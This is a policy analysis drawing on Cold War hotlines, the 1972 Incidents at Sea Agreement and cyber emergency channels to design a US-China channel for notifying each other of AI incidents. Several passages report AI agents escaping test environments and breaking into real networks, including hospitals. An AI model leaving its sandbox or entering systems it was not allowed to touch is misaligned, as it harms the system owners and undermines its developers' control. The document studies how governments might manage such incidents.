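Indian officials may, understandably, have wanted to understand the accident before discussing it. But Pakistan needed to know within minutes that the launch was unintended, and an explanation of the cause could have waited. The episode shows that silence between nuclear-armed neighbors doesn't always lead to shooting, but India and Pakistan were at peace that week and only one missile had crossed the border.

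The same instinct would be strong in an AI laboratory, where lawyers and engineers will want to know what an agent did before anyone tells a foreign government. A first notice should therefore require only what the sender already knows, which is that one of its agents is out of control, where it was last seen, and that the sender did not intend this.

### Calls that China didn't take

On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing at a Chinese base with 24 people on board. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers personally, but for hours none of his contacts would take his calls. China held the crew for 11 days.

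In February 2023, a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Washington said the balloon was for spying, while Beijing said it was a civilian airship blown off course. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, right after the shootdown. China declined, and its defense ministry later said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for talks.

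The two silences probably had different causes. In 2001, Chinese officials may have been unable to respond until their leaders had agreed on a position, and some of them may not have known the facts. A duty officer with permission to give a simple reply would have helped. In 2023, China openly chose not to talk, a problem that more staff can't fix. Some Chinese strategists argue that a reliable hotline would make the US military feel safer about operating close to China, which might encourage it to take more risks.

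This argument is weaker for a runaway AI agent, because a Chinese ministry that ignored a warning about one would mainly hurt itself. But politics could still get in the way. If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital the day after Washington announced new chip restrictions, officials in Beijing might not want to be seen talking to Americans. A purely technical contact point, such as one between the two countries' cyber emergency teams, would be more likely to stay open than a line between ministers.

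### June 1967: explaining the aircraft

The Washington-Moscow hotline had its first serious use during the Six-Day War of 1967. On the morning of June 5, a Pentagon duty officer phoned Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to say that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wanted to communicate with the president. McNamara was surprised to learn that the line, which had been operating for almost four years, ended in the Pentagon and not in the White House.

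Three days later, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast, and killed 34 of its crew. An American aircraft carrier sent planes to the scene. Soviet ships in the Mediterranean could see the planes heading toward a war zone and might have concluded that the United States was joining the war on Israel's side. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin where the planes were going and that their only purpose was to investigate. He asked Kosygin to tell the proper parties, and Kosygin passed the message to Egypt.

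The message was short and true, and it explained something Soviet forces could observe for themselves. Kosygin also forwarded it to the people who might have fired on the planes, a step that failed in Russia in 1995.

On June 10, Kosygin warned over the hotline that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel kept advancing in Syria. Johnson answered that the United States was pressing Israel to stop. He also moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast as a signal, which he left Soviet observers to notice instead of explaining it over the hotline. The war ended that day. The hotline had prevented one misunderstanding, or at least made it much less likely, but in that case the government using it wanted its rival to understand.

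### Why an AI incident is harder to read

A missile launch is physically simple. It produces a hot plume at a known place, and radars can follow the missile along a path largely determined by physics. Within about half an hour, either the missile has landed or the warning has proved false. States own nearly all long-range missiles, so the government of the country where the plume appeared can usually find out who fired.

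An AI agent inside a foreign network reveals little about who sent it, or whether anyone did, and it may be running on computers in a third country. There is also no clear moment when the incident is over, since an agent that staff have removed from one server may still be active on another. An incident that looks minor at first can look serious a few days later.

Private companies own the AI systems and usually learn of a problem before any government does. Even they may fail to recognize it, as OpenAI did when its agents left a test environment in July 2026. A Chinese official who calls Washington may reach a duty officer who has to phone several companies before giving an honest answer.

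Governments also lack a shared way to describe how severe an AI incident is. Nuclear regulators use an international scale from 1 to 7, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The scale has flaws (Chernobyl and Fukushima both rate 7, though Chernobyl released far more radiation), but an official in any country understands roughly what a 2 or a 6 means. Xiao includes risk classification and incident reporting among the areas where the United States and China could converge even while they compete.

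### Thresholds, receipts and drills

A scale for AI incidents should measure effects, because the cause is often unknown in the first hours. Three levels would probably be enough to start with:

| Level | What has happened | When to send a notice | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent left its test environment but affected no system in the other country | In a monthly summary | Looks for patterns |
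| 2 | An agent entered a system in the other country | Within a day of discovery | Warns the system's owner and sends a technical reply within a day |
| 3 | An agent disrupted an essential service or entered a military network | At once, even if the cause is unknown | Acknowledges within 15 minutes and alerts network defenders |

Putting minor events in a monthly summary keeps thousands of them away from the duty desk and so deals with the overload calculated earlier. The deadlines are guesses that the two governments would have to adjust with experience. Military networks are the most difficult case, because neither side will want to confirm what an agent reached. A sender could classify a message as level 3 and give the network addresses without saying whose they are.

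The acknowledgement should not commit the receiver to anything. It might state only that a named officer has the message, when network defenders received it and when to expect the next update. Leaders in Beijing and Washington could approve this wording in advance, so that a junior officer could send it at any hour without asking anyone. Everyone who got the first message should get a second when the incident is over, because in the false alarm of June 1980 a plane took off after the alarm had ended.

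Duty officers need enough technical training to compare a foreign log with their own, and a current list of people to call at the main laboratories. The laboratories need someone on duty at all hours to answer those calls. Hart and Goldwater also advised separating the job of deciding whether an attack was under way from that of responding to it. The same division would suit AI incidents, since an officer who commands a cyber unit may be too quick to see a reason to use it.

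Regular drills would show whether any of this works. The Washington-Moscow hotline's operators have long exchanged test messages around the clock, which keeps the equipment working and the staff alert, but these tests reach only the people at the terminals. A better drill for the AI channel would start with a made-up incident at an American laboratory and measure how long it takes for a technician at a Chinese utility to confirm the details. The drill messages would need a format that nobody could confuse with a real warning, because test data caused NORAD's false alarm in November 1979 and a test message caused its false alarms in June 1980.

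The two governments should also agree on what to do when nobody answers. The sender could repeat the message through a second route, such as an embassy or the cyber emergency teams, and both sides could promise not to treat a few hours of silence as evidence of hostile intent. China's refusal in 2023 shows that a government may refuse a call out of anger, without planning an attack.

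## Whether military confidence-building measures reduced dangerous incidents

A crisis channel helps once an incident has happened. Governments have also agreed on rules of conduct to prevent incidents, and the best regarded is the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Its reputation can be checked against rough counts of incidents from before and after the agreement.

### The agreement of 1972

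During the 1960s, the Soviet navy expanded from its own coasts to the open oceans, where it constantly met the US Navy. Soviet ships cut in front of American carriers that were launching planes. Crews aimed weapons at each other, and American jets flew low over Soviet merchant ships. In May 1967, Soviet destroyers collided with the American destroyer *Walker* on two consecutive days, and Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested that the US consider letting the Navy open fire in such cases. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after a low pass over an American carrier, killing its crew.

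Washington proposed talks in April 1968, but Moscow did not accept until November 1970. The historian David Winkler considers why in a talk printed in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). At a reception in 1971, a Soviet captain told an American delegate that the navy had put officers in their early thirties in command of its new missile cruisers, and feared that some lacked the maturity and skill to handle them. The Soviet merchant fleet had also grown large and was vulnerable to harassment. And no other Soviet service had direct ties with its American counterpart, so an agreement would bring the navy prestige at home.

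*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) lists the rules. Ships had to keep well clear of each other and not hinder a formation, especially when it was launching aircraft or refueling. They could not simulate attacks, launch objects toward passing ships or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots could not perform aerobatics over ships. Captains had to use agreed signals, mostly from the international code, and both countries had to announce dangerous activities in advance. A ship could still legally spy on another if it stayed far enough away to avoid a collision. Neither navy had to give up any ships or stay out of any part of the high seas.

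The Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances. The Americans refused, partly because such limits would have hindered their intelligence collection, so captains had to judge what "well clear" meant.

Complaints went through naval attachés, which gave the accused navy time to investigate before the two sides met at a private annual review. Officers brought photographs, charts and logs to show who was at fault. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports that Vice Admiral John Weinel, who led the American delegation at the first review in 1973, told his team to "take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets". Rivals holding a joint AI test could usefully give their delegations the same instruction.

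### Counting the incidents

The usual evidence that the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) worked is a drop in reported incidents. *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait* (Chai 2003) reports more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 potentially dangerous ones between June 1982 and June 1983. The later figure came from US Navy Secretary John Lehman, who credited the agreement for the drop. Pedrozo writes that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement, but these may be the same figures with the wrong date.

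Other counts are very different. *Russian Spy Ship off Delaware Brings Back Cold War Memories* (Naval Historical Foundation, 2017) cites a 1972 study of six years of incidents. Bogart's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's book of the same name, gives the number of cases the book lists.

| Period | What the figure includes | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1960s | Serious US-Soviet incidents (Chai) | Not given | Over 100 |
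| Six years up to about 1972 | Reported cases with Soviet ships and aircraft (Naval Historical Foundation) | 79 | About 13 |
| June 1982 to June 1983 | Potentially dangerous incidents (Lehman, in Chai) | About 40 | About 40 |
| 1945 to 1972 | Hostile encounters with Soviet and allied forces (Bogart) | About 250 | About 9 |
| 1972 to 2016 | Reportable incidents with Soviet, Russian and Chinese forces (Bogart) | Over 300 | About 7 |

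The Naval Historical Foundation thinks the 79 cases in the 1972 study were only a fraction of the real number, because many reports never reached higher command. This undercount may explain why incidents appear to have tripled under the agreement when the study is compared with Lehman's figure. After 1972, captains had more reason to report an incident, since the complaint would reach the Soviet navy. That should have raised the later counts, so the true decline may have been larger than Lehman's figure suggests.

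Chance can't explain a fall from 100 to 40, because if incidents happened independently, a navy that averaged 100 a year would nearly always record between 80 and 120. But the two numbers may not measure the same thing, and both come from the American side. In *Incidents at Sea*, another review of Winkler's book, McKinney (2019) accepts that incidents became much rarer and less severe, but criticizes Winkler for using almost no Russian sources. Incidents probably did fall substantially, but the figure of 60 percent doesn't deserve much weight.

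### Détente, experience and deployments

Relations between the two countries were improving in 1972, which helped the governments to sign the agreement and could have reduced incidents even without it. But détente was over by the time Lehman counted 40 incidents, and the reviews had continued after it ended.

In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet forces of harassing the *Harlan County*, a landing ship that was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. American officials considered postponing the annual review in protest, according to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022). A Pentagon lawyer argued that the review was the proper place to complain about violations, and the delegation went to Moscow two weeks later. The Americans socialized less than usual, and the Soviet officers kept pointing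 out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships interfered with American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The US Navy protested under the agreement and the harassment stopped. This episode is better evidence than the yearly totals, because the change came soon after a specific complaint and at a time when US-Soviet relations were very bad.

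Soviet captains would have gained experience even without an agreement. A participant at a workshop reported by the Egmont Institute (2016) suggested that Russian forces operated so little in the 1990s that they forgot how to behave in close encounters. Experience probably did matter, but the reviews were one way to gain it. According to Lehman, the Americans would raise a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review "and those practices stopped". The US Navy in turn changed how its pilots approached Soviet bombers.

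Changes in deployment are harder to rule out as an explanation. Suppose the two navies met 1,000 times a year in the late 1960s, and 100 of those encounters were dangerous. If they later met only 400 times a year and 40 encounters were dangerous, the share would still be 10%, with no sign that anyone had become more careful. The American withdrawal from Vietnam ended one long period of close contact, and the table does not include how often the ships met.

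Two facts count against this explanation. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean, but Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, finds that the two navies' behavior stayed mostly professional even after American policy brought them into closer contact again following several quiet years.

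More than 100 airmen died in the 1950s, when American planes flew near and sometimes over Soviet territory to locate radars. McKinney notes that such flights became less common from 1960, when satellites could do some of this work. Comparing deaths in the 1950s with those in the 1970s therefore overstates the agreement's effect, because satellites had already reduced them.

### Collisions off Crimea

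On February 12, 1988, the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* sailed within 12 nautical miles of the Crimean coast to assert the right of innocent passage, which lets ships cross another country's coastal waters if they do nothing harmful. Aceves (1993), in *Diplomacy at Sea*, quotes the radio warning to the *Caron*: "Soviet ships have orders to prevent violation of territorial waters". A Soviet frigate then steered into the *Yorktown* and damaged two of its missiles, while a smaller one scraped the *Caron*.

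The *Caron* reported a violation of the 1972 agreement. But the agreement covered only the high seas, and the Soviet Union regarded the site of the collisions as its own waters. The collisions were also intentional, so better seamanship would not have prevented them. The CIA thought the Soviet political leadership had almost certainly approved them, perhaps expecting light collisions to look like "a firm but measured response".

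The dispute had been growing for years. In 1979, Soviet planes staged more than 30 mock missile attacks on two American destroyers in the Black Sea, and in 1984 a Soviet plane fired cannon rounds into a destroyer's wake. Part of the trouble was that the English and Russian texts of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea differed. The English text let a country restrict passage to certain lanes where navigational safety required it, while the Russian text seemed to allow this whenever the country thought it necessary.

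The American and Soviet governments settled their dispute in September 1989 with a common interpretation of the rules. The Soviet Union accepted that warships could pass through its waters without permission, and the United States said it no longer needed to send ships there to assert that right. After that, no American warship entered Soviet waters in the Black Sea to challenge Soviet claims. In June 1989, the two militaries had also signed an agreement on dangerous activities on land, at sea and in the air, which restricted the use of lasers and interference with command networks.

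### Rules between the United States and China

The United States and China signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It created meetings on safety but no rules of conduct like those in the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. After a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, officers from both countries held a special meeting in Guam that September. The Americans complained about unsafe flying, while China objected to the surveillance flights themselves.

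China claims the right to restrict foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The United States considers surveillance there legal. In March 2009, five Chinese vessels, only one of them from the navy, surrounded the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship. Two of the five, both cargo ships, tried to snag the cable it was towing. Pedrozo doubted that an agreement between navies would help, because fisheries and maritime agencies had carried out most of the harassment since 2005. He also argued that China's navy was too weak to deserve the status such an agreement would give it. This argument is weaker now, as China had no aircraft carrier in service when he wrote and now has three.

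In November 2014, the US and Chinese defense ministries agreed on rules of behavior for encounters at sea, and they added rules for aircraft the next year. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* calls the two countries' understandings ambiguous and voluntary, though one provides for an annual assessment of incidents.

The rules did not prevent a surge in risky air intercepts. In October 2023, the Pentagon reported more than 180 Chinese intercepts of this kind against American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The count covers intercepts that American crews considered coercive or risky, and does not show how many flights passed without trouble. More American flights might explain part of the increase, but probably not all of it.

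China had also suspended the maritime safety meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. So for more than half of the two years, commanders had no regular meeting to discuss violations of the rules for their pilots. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore military talks, and American officials later reported fewer risky intercepts. The restored talks may have helped, but an order from Beijing could have had the same effect without them.

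### Why the Soviet agreement worked better

The Soviet Union did not want most of the incidents that the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement prevented. A collision caused by a reckless young captain meant losing a valuable ship for no gain. China, by contrast, seems to use dangerous intercepts to make American surveillance riskier, so following safety rules would mean giving up that tactic.

Russia has used close passes in a similar way since its relations with the West collapsed in 2014. Russian attack planes repeatedly flew low past the destroyer *Donald Cook* in April 2016, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was still in force, but regular meetings between U.S. and Russian naval professionals could not stop behavior that their governments wanted. The annual reviews continued until at least May 2021, when the two navies met in Moscow, according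 to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

In 1972, the Soviet Union was the weaker side and asked for exact distances, while the US Navy preferred loose wording. China is also the weaker side, but it has more to gain from uncertainty, because an American commander who doesn't know what Chinese pilots will do may keep farther away.

Professional contact helped where both governments wanted safety. Winkler concludes in a dissertation that the navy channel was more successful than ordinary diplomacy in changing how the navies behaved toward each other. Chai adds that naval officers shared customs and vocabulary, and had no audience to impress because the reviews were private. It is hard to know how much of this applies to other regions. Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023), in *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia*,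 consider it unclear how well existing measures will work as close tracking at sea becomes more common.

### Notice of military exercises

Other confidence-building measures were meant to reduce the fear of a surprise attack on land. Under the Stockholm Document of 1986, 35 countries in Europe and North America promised 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. They also accepted inspections at short notice, and in August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The Vienna Document followed in 1990 and later lowered the thresholds to 9,000 troops or 250 tanks.

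Fear of a surprise attack in Europe declined in those years. But Mikhail Gorbachev was also changing Soviet policy and withdrawing troops, so the decline is only weak evidence that the notices helped.

The Vienna Document requires governments to announce large military exercises 42 days ahead, but they can wait until the start to announce an exercise that surprises the troops themselves. On February 26, 2014, Russia began a snap exercise with about 150,000 troops, some of them near Ukraine, and the next day its soldiers seized Crimea's parliament. Before its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia had held an announced exercise nearby that, by its own count, involved about 8,000 troops, just under the threshold for advance notice.

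In February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation for the Russian troops massed around the country. Russia didn't answer within the required 48 hours and didn't attend the meeting Ukraine then requested. Russian and Belarusian officials said the troops in Belarus were taking part in an exercise, but on February 24 some of those troops advanced on Kyiv.

The notice rules failed to restrain a government that had decided on war. They let Ukraine put a formal question to Russia, and Russia's silence was informative, though satellite images and American intelligence had already revealed much more. The rules also did little to help when aircraft or ships came too close to each other. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) compares the texts and finds no measures in the Vienna Document like those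 in the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

### Do safety rules encourage risks?

A captain who trusts the other side to follow safety rules may sail closer to its ships. Some Chinese strategists make this argument against hotlines with the United States. In the earlier example, 1,000 encounters a year led to 100 dangerous incidents. If rules cut the dangerous share from 10 to 4 percent, the navies would have to meet 2,500 times a year before incidents returned to 100. Safety rules can therefore reduce incidents overall even if they encourage some extra risk-taking.

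The encounter in the Black Sea offers some support for the argument. American ships deliberately entered waters that the Soviet Union had warned them to leave, and Soviet officers later recalled that the *Yorktown*'s crew smiled, waved and took pictures. Both sides seem to have been confident that nobody would shoot, and years of careful contact between the navies may have contributed to that.

But the United States had been sending warships into the Black Sea since 1960, long before the agreement. Its program of challenging maritime claims, which began in 1979, targeted more than 35 countries, most of which had no such agreement with Washington. American officials feared losing legal rights they did not exercise, and they would have feared this even without the agreement. The evidence that the rules made either navy bolder is therefore weak, and incidents on the high seas appear to have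 fallen.

The argument is more convincing for US surveillance flights near China, because Beijing objects to the flights no matter how safely the pilots behave. If rules made the flights safer, the United States would have one less reason to reduce them.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

In 1970, the Soviet government had powerful new ships but did not fully trust their captains. The United States and China similarly have powerful new AI agents that they do not fully trust. Neither country benefits if an agent escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital's computer systems, so each has its own reasons to follow rules that prevent this.

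*The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace* (Bahney, Reiber and colleagues, 2021) argues against copying the naval agreement for computer networks, partly because hackers who run into each other online are unlikely to cause accidental damage, as colliding ships do. The break-ins of 2026 weaken this objection, because the developers did not intend their agents to enter real systems. Another objection still holds, which is that every server is in some country's territory, so there are no high seas where both sides have a right to operate. The American ships off Crimea ran into trouble in a similar place, where one side denied that the other had a right to be.

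The naval model fits AI-controlled ships and aircraft better because they are visible and often operate in or over international waters. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) proposes confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems to prevent dangerous incidents between the United States and China.

Both governments also have reasons to prefer vague rules about AI. They spy on each other's networks, and a loose definition of an accident would let either one explain away a captured spying tool as an accident. The two governments should agree on what the terms "SI incidents" and "AI incidents" in their September texts cover before an incident happens, because the Soviet Union and the United States resolved their own translation problem only after ships had collided.

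Finance and trade officials lead the AI talks, which still lack a counterpart to the naval officers. The joint incident reviews that Godek and Elmgren propose could provide one if engineers and network defenders exchanged complaints before meeting in private, as the navies did.

Unlike the navies, AI laboratories can count how often their agents had a chance to cause trouble. Anthropic's first search, for example, found about two incidents per 100,000 test runs. If American and Chinese laboratories started counting runs and incidents in the same way before the channel opens, the governments could later check whether the rate had fallen. The laboratories would have to search equally thoroughly each time for the rates to be comparable.

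## Cyber incident channels as a model for sharing AI incidents

American and Chinese engineers who notified each other of escaped AI agents would be doing much the same work as computer emergency response teams, or CERTs. These teams help the owners of hacked systems find and remove intruders and close the way they got in. Carnegie Mellon University set up the first in 1988, after a self-copying program disabled thousands of computers on the internet. Most countries now have a national team, and governments have spent more than a decade trying to connect the teams of rival states.

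### What one response team sends another

Suppose China's national team finds that hackers are attacking hospitals from a rented server in Ohio. Its message to the American team would usually include the server's address, the times of the attacks and a short code that identifies the malicious program. These are called indicators, and other defenders can search for them. The Chinese team would also name the affected systems, such as a brand of hospital database and the versions with the flaw, and ask for help, perhaps with taking the server offline and saving its records before the hackers wipe them.

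The American team can do all this without knowing who the hackers are, so technicians can cooperate while their governments argue about blame. But sharing indicators also shows the recipient what the sender has noticed. If the hackers work for the receiving government, they can use a list of detected servers to decide which ones to abandon. A state that reports its own runaway AI agent doesn't have this worry, because nobody is directing the agent.

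### Washington and Moscow

In June 2013, Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced three connections for cyber incidents, which the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes:

- The two national CERTs would regularly exchange technical information about malware that seemed to come from the other's territory.
- The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had linked the State Department and the Soviet and then Russian military since the 1980s, would carry formal questions about serious incidents. Staff were already on duty there around the clock. According to Security Magazine, the centers would also give notice of cyber exercises that the other side might mistake for attacks.
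- A secure voice line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

This was a sensible division of work among technicians, duty officers and political advisers. A joint working group was supposed to develop it further, but after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States suspended the presidential commission that included the group.

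The US government first used the link between the nuclear centers for a cyber matter on October 31, 2016, eight days before the presidential election, according to The Independent. On October 7, the US government had publicly accused Russia of interfering in the election. NBC Philadelphia quotes part of the emailed message: "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace."

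Russia's reply was noncommittal. CyberScoop reports that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, later told a congressional committee that the activity "seemed to have curtailed". The message may have helped, but so may the public accusation three weeks earlier, or the hackers may have had nothing more planned. A senior intelligence official told NBC that the message was "muddled" and gave no clear warning of consequences. The blog post *One day after senior intelligence official leaks details of Red Phone call* (emptywheel, 2016) criticized the official for leaking complaints about a confidential exchange. On December 29, the United States imposed sanctions, which Obama said followed "repeated private and public warnings" (*Statement on United States Actions in Response to Malicious Cyber Activity*, 2016).

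According to VOA, the link delivered the message in a crisis format that the two governments had prepared. But Washington used it to warn a government it had already accused. The planners in 2013 had mainly wanted a way to ask about incidents that one side might misread, so the 2016 message is little evidence of how well the link would work for that purpose.

After meeting President Biden in 2021, Putin said that Russia had answered every American request about cyber incidents in depth, while the United States had ignored all of Russia's, according to *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* from the Moscow think tank PIR Center. Outsiders cannot check his claim. On an AI channel, the two governments could avoid such disputes by numbering every request and publishing a joint yearly count of requests and replies.

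Talks after that meeting produced one visible result. In January 2022, Russia's security service arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil and said it had acted on an American request. The arrests suggest that cooperation is easiest against criminals whom neither government needs, but even that cooperation ended, along with the talks, after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

### The US-China understanding of 2015

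Obama and Xi Jinping reached an understanding on hacking in September 2015. They promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, or knowingly support such theft. They also promised timely answers to requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had answered, and a hotline would deal with requests that stalled.

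This is the closest precedent for the AI channel of 2026, and its review of replies is worth copying. The evidence that it reduced hacking is mixed. The American security company FireEye found that break-ins by China-based groups fell by about 90 percent in two years, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding. By late 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency was publicly saying that China was breaking its promise. The regular meetings had already stopped, after one last session under President Trump in October 2017.

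### Directories of contacts

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States and Russia, adopted 11 voluntary cyber measures in 2013 and five more in 2016. Members name contact points, offer to consult when an incident might cause tension, and encourage responsible reporting of software flaws. Researchers have rarely studied how states carry out such measures, according to interface's *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*. The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2023) found that only a few of the secretariats running directories of such contacts tested how quickly the contacts answered. It also warned that contact details go out of date.

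The United Nations opened a worldwide directory of national contacts for cyber incidents on May 9, 2024. It grew out of a decade of negotiations, according to Dominioni's *Confidence-building measures* (2026), and 92 states had named contacts by the launch. A few weeks later, the UN's disarmament office sent the first "ping", an email that contacts had to acknowledge within 24 hours. It held the first simulation exercise in March 2025. Membership had reached 116 states by February 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025). In July 2026, Russia's delegate put membership at 125, or about two thirds of UN members.

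States can name both a diplomatic and a technical contact. PIR Center's *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?* describes Russia's original proposal, in which the diplomat would arrange consultations and handle political questions, while the technician would exchange data and give practical help. The AI channel needs the same split. It also needs a stricter test, because an escaped agent can do a great deal in 24 hours.

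The clearest public sign that anyone uses the directory is a Russian complaint recorded in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, a machine transcript of the July 2026 meeting. The Russian delegate said that some capitals had ignored Russia's requests for political reasons, that some states had named offices with no authority to cooperate or no one available around the clock, and that some contacts no longer worked. Other delegates worried about too many requests. Vanuatu's delegate said that in small countries the same few officials answer for several networks, and Australia's delegate warned against overwhelming them. These remarks don't show that the directory has settled an incident.

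On testing, Argentina's delegate said that the directory's success will depend on states trusting it enough to use it, which a ping cannot establish. Tonga described how such trust helped when hackers attacked its health system in 2025. It got help quickly because its response team already had relationships with partners. But those partners were friendly, and Tonga credited the relationships, not the UN list.

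More than two years after the launch, the members still have no standard form for messages, though the UN secretariat has drafted one. Thailand wants the form to show how urgent and how confidential a message is, while Russia thinks the draft would suit diplomats but not technicians, who need precise data. Some states also proposed a common glossary of technical terms, but according to Dominioni, opponents expected the work to be slow and unsuccessful. States settled for sharing their national views on terms. The United States and China have only two positions to reconcile, but "AI incident" is newer and vaguer than most terms in such a glossary.

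### When a report reaches the attackers

The most valuable information defenders share is often about a software flaw that the maker hasn't fixed yet. Hackers want this information too, and China's rules on reporting flaws show how it can reach them.

China's July 2021 rules require security flaws to be reported to the government within 48 hours of discovery, according to a podcast summary from Lawfare. The rules also ban telling any foreign party except the maker of the affected product, according to Binary Defense, a security company. In late 2021, a researcher at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in software around the world, and told the foundation that maintains it. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not also reported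 the flaw promptly to the ministry, according to the Atlantic Council.

The researchers Dakota Cary and Kristin del Rosso traced what happened to the reports. The ministry shares its database with CNCERT/CC, China's national response team, whose partners include known offensive hacking organizations, according to Duo's *How security flaws became a national resource in China*. Cary and del Rosso also found that a branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had access. Leaked chats from the Chinese hacking company i-Soon indicate that a hacking contest, the Tianfu Cup, was probably another route, supplying flaws to the police ministry, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

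This is strong evidence that Chinese hackers can see the reports, but weaker evidence that they used any particular one in an attack. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use, and in 2017 criminals and governments attacked computers worldwide with a tool stolen from the National Security Agency. China therefore has good reason to be cautious about what it tells the United States. Uncomfortably for an AI channel, CNCERT/CC is the natural office to receive a technical warning from the United States.

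Microsoft ran into the problem with its Active Protections Program, which gives security companies details of flaws in Microsoft products before they are made public, so that the companies can prepare defenses. In July 2025, hackers broke into organizations around the world through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft blamed some of the attacks on Chinese groups. ProPublica reports that the attacks began as early as July 7, a day before Microsoft released a patch, which the hackers then got around.

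Several experts suspected a leak from Microsoft's early warning program, according to Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. Microsoft investigated, but no public evidence proves a leak. The hackers may have learned of the flaw another way, since a researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a contest in Berlin that May. Microsoft still restricted access for companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government (Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025)). Those companies now get a general written description instead of working attack code (Paganini (2025), *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*).

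Sharing a description of a flaw instead of working attack code gives owners more time to fix it. Suppose 1,000 servers have the flaw, and each day their owners fix 5 percent of those still open. A hacker who gets working code on the first day can attack all 1,000, while one who needs ten days to write it from a description will find about 600 still open (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). The real gain is smaller, because withholding the code also slows down defenders who would have used it to test their protections.

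The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking a secret, a secret sent to all 125 members of the UN directory has about a 72 percent chance of leaking (1 − 0.99^125). A bilateral channel has only one recipient, but that recipient may be the government most interested in using the secret.

### Sanctions and export rules

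Governments can also unintentionally cut contact between response teams. Hundreds of teams exchange warnings through the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an American nonprofit. FIRST suspended Huawei's team in 2019, after the United States restricted exports to the Chinese company. It suspended the Russian and Belarusian teams in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Defenders in those countries lost a source of warnings and became harder for other members to reach.

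Laws on both sides could obstruct the AI channel in the same way. Since 2022, American companies have needed a license for some activities related to disclosing security flaws to bodies linked to the Chinese government, according to the law firm Linklaters' *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place*. China's ban on telling foreigners about flaws restricts disclosure in the other direction. If a Chinese laboratory's agent broke into an American utility through an unknown flaw, the laboratory could tell the software's maker and Beijing, but apparently not the utility. The two governments should write exceptions for AI incident notices now, so that a laboratory's lawyers do not have to interpret export rules during an emergency.

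### Why an AI incident doesn't fit the usual form

Cyber response teams have had decades to agree on how to describe a problem. Most software flaws get a number in a public catalog, so technicians in Beijing and Washington can confirm they are discussing the same flaw. AI laboratories and governments in the two countries have no such catalog for AI failures. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the governments to establish a way to define urgent safety concerns, but neither has published one.

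The break-ins of 2026 showed that the laboratories also hold most of the facts. But in the UN talks, states were wary of giving companies their own contact points, and Dominioni lists China and the United States among those that urged caution. The AI channel will therefore probably run between governments, with the laboratories' engineers on call.

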